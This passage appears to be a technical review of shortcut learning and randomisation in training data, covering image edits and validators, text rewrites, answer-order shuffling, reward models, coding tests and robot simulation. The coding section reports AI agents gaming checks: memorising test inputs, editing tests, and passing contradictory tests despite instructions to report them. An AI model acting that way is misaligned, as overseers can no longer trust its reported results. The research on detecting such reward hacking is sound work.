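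The team's remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer on each type of edit. Another trained component predicts which kind of change a new image shows and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It needs a list of the shortcuts and an edit for each, but no labels for which shortcuts each image contains.

### How closely trained networks follow the rule

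Alavi first checked the rule on simulated data that met its assumptions. With 100,000 training examples, the rule differed from the fitted model on 0.39% of 7,680 flip groups, all with margins close to zero. When the rule predicted that covering a shortcut would break a group, it was right 98.4% of the time. This fell to 35% when the simulation edited only half of the training inputs, because the covered shortcuts kept some of their weight.

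Deep networks are not linear, so Alavi next used the pictures of cats and dogs with four added marks (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating) and trained networks with each of the 16 possible combinations of covered marks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% with no coverage to 70.9% with full coverage, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Where the rule predicted a loss of support, meaning that a newly covered mark had been pointing to the right answer while an uncovered one misled, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Of all the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction.

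One prediction failed. Further coverage should not have affected groups whose misleading marks were all covered already, but they lost 8.5 points. The rule applies only when the core feature is intact, but in these small pictures the animal is sometimes unrecognisable. The network had been using the marks to classify those pictures correctly.

In a larger version with eight marks, Alavi randomised four. On pictures where only the other four misled, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Randomising some marks gave no protection against the rest, so the networks had not learned to ignore marks in general.

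The effect was smaller in real photographs. Alavi added a second shortcut to Waterbirds, a semi-transparent watermark that matched the bird in 90% of training images. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after randomising the background, to 85.8% after randomising the watermark, and to 98.2% after randomising both.

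### Edits that change the right answer

Suppose an image editor is meant to replace the lake behind a duck but also turns the duck into a crow. The picture keeps its label, "waterbird", so it now trains the model to label a crow as a waterbird. Developers usually have a validator, a person or another model that checks each edit. A false accept is an edit that passes this check even though it changed the right answer.

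False accepts make the core feature look less reliable than it is. If the core feature is right with probability p in the original data, and a fraction δ of the training inputs are false accepts, then in the edited data it is right with probability

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

The core feature's log-odds fall accordingly, while the uncovered shortcuts keep their full weight. Let R be the sum of the uncovered weights. All flip groups stay correct as long as the false-accept rate is below

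δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), where σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R))

In the example, p is 0.943, which corresponds to the core weight of 2.8. With A covered, R is 2.5 and σ(R) is 0.924, so the tolerance is (0.943 − 0.924) / 0.885, or about 2%. With A and B covered, R is 1.0, σ(R) is 0.731, and the tolerance is about 24%. With all three covered, it is 50%.

A false-accept rate of 5%, for example, lowers the core weight from 2.8 to 2.18. If only A is covered, the worst margin is 2.18 − 2.5 = −0.32 and the classifier fails. If B is covered too, the worst margin is 1.18 and the classifier succeeds. Each additional edit type therefore makes the training more tolerant of bad edits, provided that it doesn't add too many bad edits itself.

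The formula assumes that the answers are equally common. If one answer makes up only 20% of the data, the classifier starts with a preference of 1.39 for the other, which has to be added to R. The tolerance with A and B covered then shrinks from 24% to 3%, and with only A covered the worst group fails even if every edit is valid. For the birds with watermarks, Alavi first predicted tolerances of 10% with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, but the networks failed well below those rates. The smaller class contained only 21% of the birds, and correcting for this lowered the predicted tolerances to 3% and 21%, which matched the results. With the background covered, a false-accept rate of 5% cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

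With all four marks covered, worst-group accuracy on the cats and dogs fell gradually, with no sharp threshold, from 73.3% without false accepts to 54.7% when false accepts made up 30% of the data.

### One bad edit among a thousand

The problem is worse when the data contain no noise and the model fits every training example. Suppose that in the original pictures, the label always matches both the type of bird and a shortcut that the edits don't randomise, such as the watermark. A faulty edit then puts a landbird into a picture that has the "waterbird" label and the matching watermark. The model ignores the background because the edits randomise it.

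A genuine picture of a landbird with a waterbird's watermark belongs to the worst group, because its watermark is misleading. It matches the bad edit in both features that the model uses, bird and watermark, so a model that has learned to call the bad edit "waterbird" must also call this picture "waterbird". The same applies to every other picture in the worst group.

Alavi proves that under mild conditions the model ends up giving the core feature no weight. The proof concerns the solution with the largest margin, which standard training slowly approaches on data of this kind. The additive rule also holds for this solution, with weights that depend on the strength of each feature's signal instead of how often the feature is right. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, as soon as the model had fitted it.

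The result holds only if the uncovered shortcut gives the right answer in every genuine training example. A single genuine picture with a misleading watermark gives the core feature some weight again. Another defence is a penalty on large weights, which means the model doesn't have to fit an unusual example. With a moderate penalty, the simulation tolerated up to 5 false accepts per 1,000 examples, and a penalty ten times as strong raised that limit to 30.

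### How often validators miss bad edits

Alavi tried InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, on 200 images from each of several datasets. On the three datasets with exact outlines to check the result against, it altered the main object in 75% to 81% of the images. The validator, a vision-language model that takes pictures and text as input, judged whether the main object and its class were unchanged. Of the edits it accepted, 38.5% had altered the object on Waterbirds with watermarks, 63.7% on the original Waterbirds and 81.4% on UrbanCars. An altered object may still belong to the same class, so the share of wrongly accepted edits is probably lower.

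Preventing the editor from changing the object worked much better than checking the edits afterwards. When Alavi used a different editor that repainted only the area outside the object's outline, or pasted the original object back, just 1 of about 6,900 accepted edits in the later tests had altered the object.

Validators are especially unreliable when something is searching for their weaknesses. Alavi trained a network to make edits that change a classifier's predictions, and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, as the validator. On the cats and dogs, the network learned to cover 70% to 99% of the picture with stripes and a green texture. CLIP had to choose between "cat" and "dog", and it accepted about three quarters of these edits because it gave the original answer a probability slightly above the required 50%. Overall, it accepted 79% of the cat and dog edits that destroyed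 or replaced the animal, and 92% of the bird edits that destroyed or replaced the bird.

### Three ways to test the finished model

The most direct test is to measure accuracy on every flip group. Benchmark makers who assemble images from parts can do this easily, because they can produce as many images of each combination as they like. It is hard with collected data, because the number of groups doubles with each added shortcut, reaching 256 with eight shortcuts, and the most informative groups are the rarest.

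Worst-group accuracy summarises these results in one number, but it can hide both progress and damage. In the example with A, B and C, it is 0% before and after randomising B, although the worst margin has improved and the model now fails on a second group.

The second test needs no examples of rare combinations. The tester applies a valid edit to ordinary inputs and counts how often the prediction changes. On Waterbirds, swapping the background changed 13.1% of predictions for a normally trained classifier and 1.5% for one trained with randomised backgrounds. The two tests can give conflicting results. The last-layer method DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds, but swapping the background still changed 8.4% of its predictions.

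Counting changed predictions can also miss a shortcut when there are several. In the example, an input on which all the cues agree has a margin of 7.3. Reversing A lowers the margin by twice A's weight, to 3.3, but the answer stays the same because B and C still support it. In the experiment with eight marks, randomising any single mark changed at most 1.3% of predictions, even though the networks got every picture wrong when all eight marks were misleading. A third test therefore measures how far the edit moves the model's score, whether or not the answer changes. Alavi compares this shift with the effect of harmless edits, such as a slight crop, because almost any change to a picture moves the score a little.

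### An upper limit on the error

Alavi also shows how to turn such measurements into a guarantee for any kind of model. If the model makes an error after a valid edit, then either it was already wrong on the original input or the edit changed its prediction. The error on edited inputs is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the rate at which valid edits change predictions.

The tester can't observe that rate directly, because some accepted edits are false accepts. Suppose their share is at most d. Even if none of them changed a prediction, valid edits would still make up at least 1 − d of the accepted ones, so dividing the measured rate by 1 − d gives an upper limit. To find d, somebody checks a random sample of accepted edits. Adding allowances for chance gives the bound:

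error on edited inputs ≤ e + a₁ + (c + a₂) / (1 − d)

Here, e is the measured error on ordinary inputs and c is the share of accepted edits that change the prediction. With several types of edit, the tester calculates the fraction for each and uses the largest. For a sample of n, each allowance is √(ln(1/β) / 2n), where β is the accepted risk that this particular estimate is too low.

Suppose there are two types of edit and the bound is to hold with 95% confidence. The model gets 2% of 2,000 ordinary inputs wrong, and its predictions change on at most 1.5% of 2,000 accepted edits of either type. An audit of 50 edits of each type finds no false accepts. The permitted risk of 5% is split equally among the ordinary error, the changed predictions and the audits, and the last two shares are split again between the two types. This gives a₁ = 3.2%, a₂ = 3.5% and d = 9.1%, so the error is at most

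2% + 3.2% + (1.5% + 3.5%) / 0.909 ≈ 10.7%

Most of this comes from the allowances. With ten times as many inputs and edits, the bound would be about 5.9%. Alavi's bounds were loose in the same way. For Waterbirds with watermarks, they were between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured errors were 1.6% to 1.8%. For the cats and dogs, the bounds averaged 40% and the measured error 27%.

The bound leaves out several things:

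- It doesn't cover shortcuts that none of the edits change.
- It covers one edit at a time. In one simulation, adding up the terms for two edits suggested an error of at most 52%, but the model got every input wrong when both shortcuts were reversed together.
- It is an average over all inputs, so it doesn't limit the error in a rare group. If the edits set a shortcut at random, the bound also doesn't apply to conditions in which the shortcut always misleads.
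- The validator must not reject valid edits selectively. When Alavi simulated one that rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed a prediction, the bound was wrong in 98% of trials. At 50% it always held.
- The tester needs fresh data. Inputs and audits that helped to choose the edits or train the model don't count.

### Finding shortcuts and randomising them in turn

Alavi combines these tests into a training procedure called PEEL, for Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn:

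1. Train a model in the ordinary way, and draw up a list of candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each edit to images that were not used in training, and keep the results that the validator accepts.
3. Measure how far each type of edit moves the model's score. Keep the types that move it significantly more than harmless edits do.
4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type. Drop the type if its false-accept rate could plausibly exceed 15%, which is the case once four of the 50 are bad.
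5. Train a new model with the surviving edits applied to every training image, and return to step 2. Stop when no new type of edit passes.

In the linear model, the size of the change in step 3 shows how much weight a shortcut has, so the procedure can find the shortcuts with the most weight first. It does not require a record of which training image contains which shortcut.

On the cats and dogs, PEEL found all four marks in every run and reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, as good as training with all four covered from the start. The candidate edits included a deliberately faulty one that replaced the animal with one of the other species but kept the label. The audit rejected this edit every time. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy was 60.8%.

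A second version, MD-PEEL, draws up the list of candidates itself. It compares images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about with training images that it gets right with the highest confidence. Another model describes the images in words, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, for example that the confident cases more often have the sea in the background. MD-PEEL then looks for an edit to test each hypothesis. In the first set of experiments, it could choose only from edits that Alavi had prepared for each benchmark, so these experiments show that it can pick the right edit from a short list but not that it can come up with one.

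### Results with prepared and generated edits

In other experiments, an image generator produced the edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which is linked to gender in the training data. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs whose breed is linked to the location. The table shows the hard version in which each breed has one typical location. The last row gives the best result of three methods that need group labels (group DRO, DFR and JTT). JTT gives extra weight to examples that an early version of the model got wrong.

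| Method | Waterbirds with watermarks | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 |
| PEEL, prepared edits | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, prepared edits | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| Best method with group labels | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 80.1 |

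With prepared edits, both versions beat the methods that use group labels on all three datasets that have such edits. On UrbanCars, PEEL also nearly eliminated the Whac-A-Mole pattern. Accuracy dropped by 0.5 points on unusual backgrounds and 2.1 points on unusual objects, and didn't drop when both were unusual.

With generated edits, the method still improved on ordinary training in four of these five columns, but scored below the best method with group labels in all five. It scored above the best method with group labels on a second version of Spawrious, in which several breeds share several locations (46.5% against 44.1%). The main problem was again edits that left the shortcut unchanged. None of the editors that Alavi tried could reliably add or remove a watermark. On UrbanCars, the three runs ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%, depending on which hypotheses each had confirmed.

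Generated edits failed on CelebA. An editor can't change gender separately from the rest of a portrait, as it can with a background, and the validator rejected most attempts. In two of three runs the audit dropped every hypothesis, so the procedure returned the original model. The third run kept edits involving beards and sports stadiums, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%. ShortcutProbe, an existing method that needs neither group labels nor edits, reached 82.4%. It also did better than generated edits on Waterbirds and UrbanCars.

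Alavi set a target in advance that generated edits should beat the best method without group labels on at least three of five datasets. They did so on two. The step that tests hypotheses was also too lenient. It confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, which replaced a background with another of the same type or moved a watermark without removing it. A stricter comparison confirmed none of the placebos and left the final choice of edits unchanged, but Alavi introduced this comparison after seeing the results.

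All the audits in these experiments were automatic and relied on known outlines or a second model, so they don't show how well a human check would work. The paper has a single author, who used AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments. The additive rule and the tolerance formula are simple enough to verify by hand. The figures for deep networks can't be checked this way, so other groups would need to repeat them, although the UrbanCars results for ordinary training are close to those Li and colleagues published earlier.

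## Randomising text, answer order and preference data

Text also contains dataset artefacts, but they are harder to edit than the background of a photograph. Text has no outline separating the part that determines the right answer from the rest, and changing a single word can change a sentence's meaning.

### Tell-tale words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers wrote the hypotheses for the standard datasets. They can write a contradiction by adding "not" and an entailment by reusing the premise's words. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, examined both patterns in SNLI, one of these datasets. Contradiction was the most common label among hypotheses with a negation word. Models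 trained on SNLI were right less than 10% of the time on a test set of hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but don't follow from it.

### Rewriting a sentence to flip its label

Unlike the edits in the earlier sections, which change a shortcut and keep the label, counterfactual rewriting changes the label. A person changes as few words as possible to make a different answer correct, and both versions go into the training data. In Joshi and He's example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Replacing "eating" with "drinking" produces a contradiction.

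Each word that the two versions share now occurs once with each label, so its log-odds are zero, and only the changed word predicts the answer. Nobody has to identify the shortcut, because the worker only needs to know what makes an answer right.

This also removes legitimate evidence. The number is a core feature too, because replacing "two" with "three" would have produced a contradiction. But "two" occurs in both versions of the example, so a model trained on many such pairs learns to compare verbs and ignore numbers.

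Joshi and He analyse the problem in a linear model in which the core features and the shortcuts are equally informative at first. They compare each trained model with an ideal one that uses all the core features and no shortcuts, on data where the shortcuts carry no information. Let a be the share of the core features' signal (measured by their squared means) that belongs to the features the rewrites change. Solving their equations gives the mean squared difference from the ideal model:

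ordinary data: 1/6

rewritten data: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

If the rewrites change every core feature, a is 1 and the error disappears. If they change only features that carry a third of the signal, the error is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.17 from ordinary data. The break-even point is a = 1/2. (The paper puts it at about 0.77, but its own definitions give 1/2.)

Joshi and He then sorted existing rewrites by type and trained a language model, RoBERTa, on one type at a time. Every training set had 1,400 examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent on tests made from each type of rewrite, averaged over five runs.

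| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Word replacements and insertions helped on tests of the same type and hurt on all the other types shown here. Phrase replacement, a broad category that overlaps with the others, hurt less. The runs varied by up to five points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. There, training data that included word replacements beat ordinary data on all five types of test.

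The variety of rewrites mattered more than the number of examples. When Joshi and He included more types of rewrite but kept the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different inference dataset rose. When they added more examples instead, the rewritten data did better than ordinary data up to about 2,000 examples and worse beyond that. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already found that rewritten data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

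The rewrites strengthened an existing artefact. Workers often flipped a label by adding a negation, so a larger share of the hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions. On test examples that contain such a word but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with rewritten data.

Later work has mostly tried to make the rewrites more varied and cheaper. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model wrote looser rewrites of film reviews to train a program that judges whether a review is positive. The program did better with these than with the workers' minimal rewrites on most tests with text from other sources, but not on tests that people had written by the minimal method. *SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to change the words that determine the label. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes another system, DISCO, which adds a second model to filter the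 results. The filter is important because a rewrite that fails to flip the answer enters the training data with a wrong label, as a false accept does.

These methods address the complaint about variety better than the complaint about coverage, because they still depend on a choice of which words matter. SALAD chooses the grammatical classes that most affect a model's accuracy. If the model relies on a shortcut, those classes could include the words that form it.

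### Shuffling the options

A model can use the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question as a shortcut. Suppose the right answer is A in 40% of the training questions and B, C and D in 20% each. When the content doesn't settle the answer, the model does better by favouring A, with a log-odds bonus of log(0.40/0.20) = 0.69 over each other option. Putting the options in random order makes each position right a quarter of the time and reduces the bonus to zero. Unlike most edits to text, shuffling almost never changes the right answer, except in questions with options such as "both A and B".

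The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's choice changes when the order changes. *Maya a1* (2026) separates the effect of shuffling from that of extra training. Before training, a model that picks from a list of options had a flip rate of 25.8%. Fine-tuning on 2,818 examples in a fixed order lowered it to 11.4%, while fine-tuning on the same examples in a new random order on every pass lowered it to 7.2%. Shuffling therefore accounted for 4.2 points of the 18.6-point improvement, and training on the task accounted for the rest.

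A model can also prefer a position or a letter without having learned this from the questions at hand. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports earlier findings that the letters A to D are themselves a main cause. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, split the overall preference for certain letters into two parts. They show each question with every option in every position equally often. A model that always picks the same option then picks each letter equally often, so only the questions with changing answers can produce a preference. It follows that

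overall unevenness = flip rate × unevenness among the questions that flip

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the rates at which the model picks each letter. If 20% of the questions flip and the unevenness among them is 15 percentage points, the overall figure is only 3 points. A small overall figure can therefore hide a strong bias on the questions about which the model is unsure.

Two common corrections affect different parts of this product. Subtracting the model's estimated preference for each letter mainly lowers the second factor. Combining the answers from an ordering and its reverse mainly lowers the flip rate, but Ok and colleagues found that part of this reduction comes from choosing the same wrong option each time.

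Consistency is a weak goal in training for the same reason. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes training on several orderings of each question together, with a reward for choosing the same option in all of them. This reduced selection bias on seven benchmarks. A model that always chose the longest option would also be consistent, so the training needs a reward for correct answers as well. That reward is imperfect, because a model with only four options will sometimes guess correctly. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists small answer spaces among the things that let a model earn reward without solving the task.

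Estimates of how much answer order affects accuracy differ widely. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) shuffled the options in questions that each have several right answers, and all three models tested lost accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku's share of questions answered exactly right fell by 24 points. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) reports changes of less than one point for two models on medical questions. But average accuracy can stay the same while some answers flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the medical result does not rule out a high flip rate.

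### Why a reward model passes its shortcuts on

Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the results. A reward model gives each answer a score s, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

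A lead of 2.2 points means a 90% chance of winning. The developers then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward.

Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of the comparisons because careful answers tend to be longer. If length is the only cue the reward model uses, it learns to score the longer answer higher by log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. Length is a fair guide to quality in the original answers, but a chatbot trained on this reward can raise its score by padding its answers without taking more care. Training the chatbot therefore weakens the correlation between length and quality that made the shortcut useful. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists formatting and other quirks of style as further shortcuts.

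Developers can remove a known shortcut, such as answer length, by reweighting the comparisons, as with the birds and their backgrounds. The longer answer then wins only half of the weighted total. This requires listing the features to balance, and style has too many to list.

### Pairs that differ in quality and pairs labelled as ties

Srivastava and colleagues propose a method called Crome that starts from a list of relevant qualities instead. It works as follows:

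1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an existing answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, and changes as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a new pair, and the better version gets the label "winner".
3. The method takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair gets the label "tie".
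4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs. The method keeps only those that this model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. A new reward model trains on the original and the added pairs together.

A rewrite that makes an answer clearer will often make it longer too. The pairs from step 2 alone could therefore teach the reward model to prefer length. Under an unrelated question, the same two answers still differ in length, but the clearer one is no longer a better answer. If the reward model scores the longer one higher anyway, it pays a penalty. For a tie, the loss is

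−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the scores and σ(d) is the probability of winning with a lead of d. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart.

In principle, a reward model could still fit both the pairs with winners and the ties by rewarding length only in answers that address the question. The paper's theorem does not rule this out. It shows that the error grows only slowly with the number of shortcuts, but it assumes ideal rewrites and shortcuts that don't change when a relevant quality does. Length violates the second assumption if making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

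The team trained reward models on a public preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench, where the model picks the better of two answers. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds pairs to the training data.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
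| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome had a higher average score than RRM in all six comparisons, which covered three base models with two types of reward model each. Most of that lead comes from the safety questions. Crome scored below RRM on ordinary chat in five of the comparisons and on hard chat in three.

reWordBench tests for shortcuts more directly by altering the RewardBench questions and answers in ways that should not affect the result, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With a version of the reward model that reads both answers at once, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the unaltered benchmark, only slightly better than RRM's 21.5% drop. The added pairs made the reward model more accurate overall but only slightly less sensitive to irrelevant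 changes.

The ablations, which leave out or replace one part of the method, support the use of ties. Reward models trained without ties did worse on both benchmarks than those trained with any of the kinds of tie tested. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. Paraphrasing an answer and labelling the two versions a tie can accidentally change the content, producing a false accept, in which a pair is labelled a tie although one answer is better. Replacing Gemini with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, reduced the benefit but did not remove it.

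Srivastava and colleagues also had a language model write several answers to each question, then had Crome and a standard reward model each choose one. With 32 answers per question, GPT-4, as judge, preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the standard model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. This is useful evidence because having more candidates gives a flawed reward model more chances to pick an answer that merely looks good. But GPT-4 may have stylistic preferences, and choosing among finished answers tests a reward model less severely than training a chatbot to score well on it.

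### Tests that a program can pass without solving the problem

For programming tasks, developers can reward a model for passing tests, which run the program on given inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. This reward doesn't favour long or well-formatted answers, but the tests cover only a few inputs, and a program can treat those inputs as special cases. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case: a coding agent that was supposed to build a compiler wrote 2,900 lines that looked up memorised test inputs.

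Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used randomised names to catch answers that don't state a general rule. Their tasks describe trains and ask for a logical rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model can pass a simple check by listing the answers, such as "train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound". A stricter check renames all the trains and cars before it applies the rule. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because no train is called train0 any more.

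The team trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 that differed only in the check used for the reward. For the copy trained with the simple check, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

Renaming guards only against shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that identified each eastbound train by a full description of its cars would still identify those trains after renaming, but it would be just as useless for new ones. The experiment also used only one kind of logic task.

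Another approach is to add more tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python exercises, with five runs using a small set of about 3 tests per exercise and five using a larger set of about 105 different ones. The model trained with the small set earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new exercises, where both models were graded with the larger set, it scored only 0.20 points lower (90% interval from 0.42 higher to 0.74 lower). The larger set thus removed the inflated scores but added little or no measurable ability.

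Zhang attributes this to the small set mostly rewarding mistakes the model was already making. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set stayed about the same during training, and the untrained model produced the same kinds of wrong output. The training method compares several attempts at each exercise and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wrong programs that pass the small set get the same reward as correct ones, so training favours the wrong ones only when every passing attempt in a group is wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups with a passing attempt. Two other small models gave similar results. The rewarded mistakes did not increase in the main runs of 400 steps or in a continuation to 800 steps. Zhang makes no claim about longer runs or larger models.

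*Arctic-SWE* (2026) found a much larger benefit from better tests. It took 4,889 software repair tasks whose tests had accepted shortcuts, and strengthened the tests to reject them. Training with the stronger tests led to a score of 59.1 after 200 steps, while training on the same tasks with the original tests had reached at most 55.5 by step 350. One likely reason the benefit was larger than in Zhang's experiment is that all of these tasks had tests known to be too loose, while 173 of Zhang's 250 exercises had shown no such problem beforehand.

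*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) also reports gains from training with generated tests instead of the original ones, with 16 tests per task in both cases. But the two runs executed the programs with different software, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. The team also dropped tasks whose only test already appeared in the question.

### Hiding the tests

Hidden tests can measure the problem even when they aren't used in training. In SpecBench, coding agents build 30 larger systems, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden ones combine the same features, for example in a database query that joins, groups and filters. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but they scored lower on the hidden tests, and the gap grew with the size of the system. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for systems that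 take fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those that take more than 25,000. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their programs did not close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

Whatever its cause, the gap shows that the visible tests overstate how well the systems work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database may also get the features to work separately but fail to connect them. The larger gaps of weaker models fit this explanation as well.

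Cheating learned in one setting can carry over to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat in a small training environment also cheated on two standard sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder one.

Developers can also restrict what an agent sees and changes while it works. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passes must violate those instructions. On one set of software repair tasks, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time despite instructions to stop and report faulty tests.

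Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Other agents could still write special cases for the test inputs or redefine what it means for two values to be equal. Letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

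## Randomising simulated worlds for robots

In a simulator, developers control everything that a robot's policy observes. They can repaint a table or make a cup heavier by changing a number, so they don't need an image editor or object outlines. Recolouring a surface can't produce a false accept, because the simulator calculates the reward from the positions of the objects, which recolouring doesn't change.

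### Practising in an imperfect copy of reality

Reinforcement learning takes a very large number of attempts. A real robot makes them slowly and may break something, while a simulator allows almost unlimited practice, quickly and without damage. But friction, lighting and the delay between a command and the movement differ somewhat between the simulator and the real world, so a policy trained in simulation usually performs worse on a real robot.

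A policy can also exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose a simulator lets a gripper's fingers sink slightly into an object before it calculates the force of contact. A policy could learn to hold a cup in a way that works only because of this overlap, so it would earn the full reward in training but drop a real cup.

### A new world for every episode

Domain randomisation means training a policy in many simulated worlds whose appearance or physics is drawn at random. A list of numbers ξ, the parameter vector, describes each world, with entries for textures, lighting, friction, mass, delay and so on. (It can also include the position of the goal.) The makers choose a probability distribution p for ξ, often by giving each parameter a range in which all values are equally likely. Training then looks for

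best policy = the policy that maximises the average of V(policy, ξ) over draws of ξ from p

where V(policy, ξ) is the expected return, the total reward the policy can expect from one episode in world ξ. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe the usual procedure, which comes down to these steps:

1. Build a simulator, calibrate it against the real robot, and choose a range for each uncertain parameter.
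2. At the start of an episode, draw ξ and set up the simulated world accordingly.
3. Run the policy for the whole episode without telling it ξ, and record its observations, actions and rewards.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the policy by reinforcement learning.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average return stops rising, then put the policy on the real robot without further training.

Early successes included a quadrotor controller trained only on rendered scenes (2016) and an OpenAI robot hand that handled objects after training entirely in simulation (2018). OpenAI randomised both the objects' appearance and physical properties such as friction.

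### Appearance and what the policy can ignore

The colour of a table has no effect on which movement is best. Once the simulation's designers randomise the colour, it also does not predict the best movement, so using it does not improve a policy's performance.

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, tested how far this works. They trained two simulated robot arms, a Fetch and a Jaco, to reach for a red ball. They trained some policies on the same scene throughout. For others, they changed the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every time step, but kept the physics fixed. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over training runs, for arms that also had joint sensors. None of the changes in the lower five rows occurred in training.

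| Test scene | Fetch, fixed look | Fetch, randomised | Jaco, fixed look | Jaco, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Red cube added | 24.3 | 96.3 | 25.8 | 97.0 |
| Reflective surface | 57.0 | 98.5 | 61.8 | 94.6 |
| Dim light | 32.5 | 98.3 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0 | 15.3 | 39.9 | 35.6 |
| Robot invisible | 0 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 91.6 |

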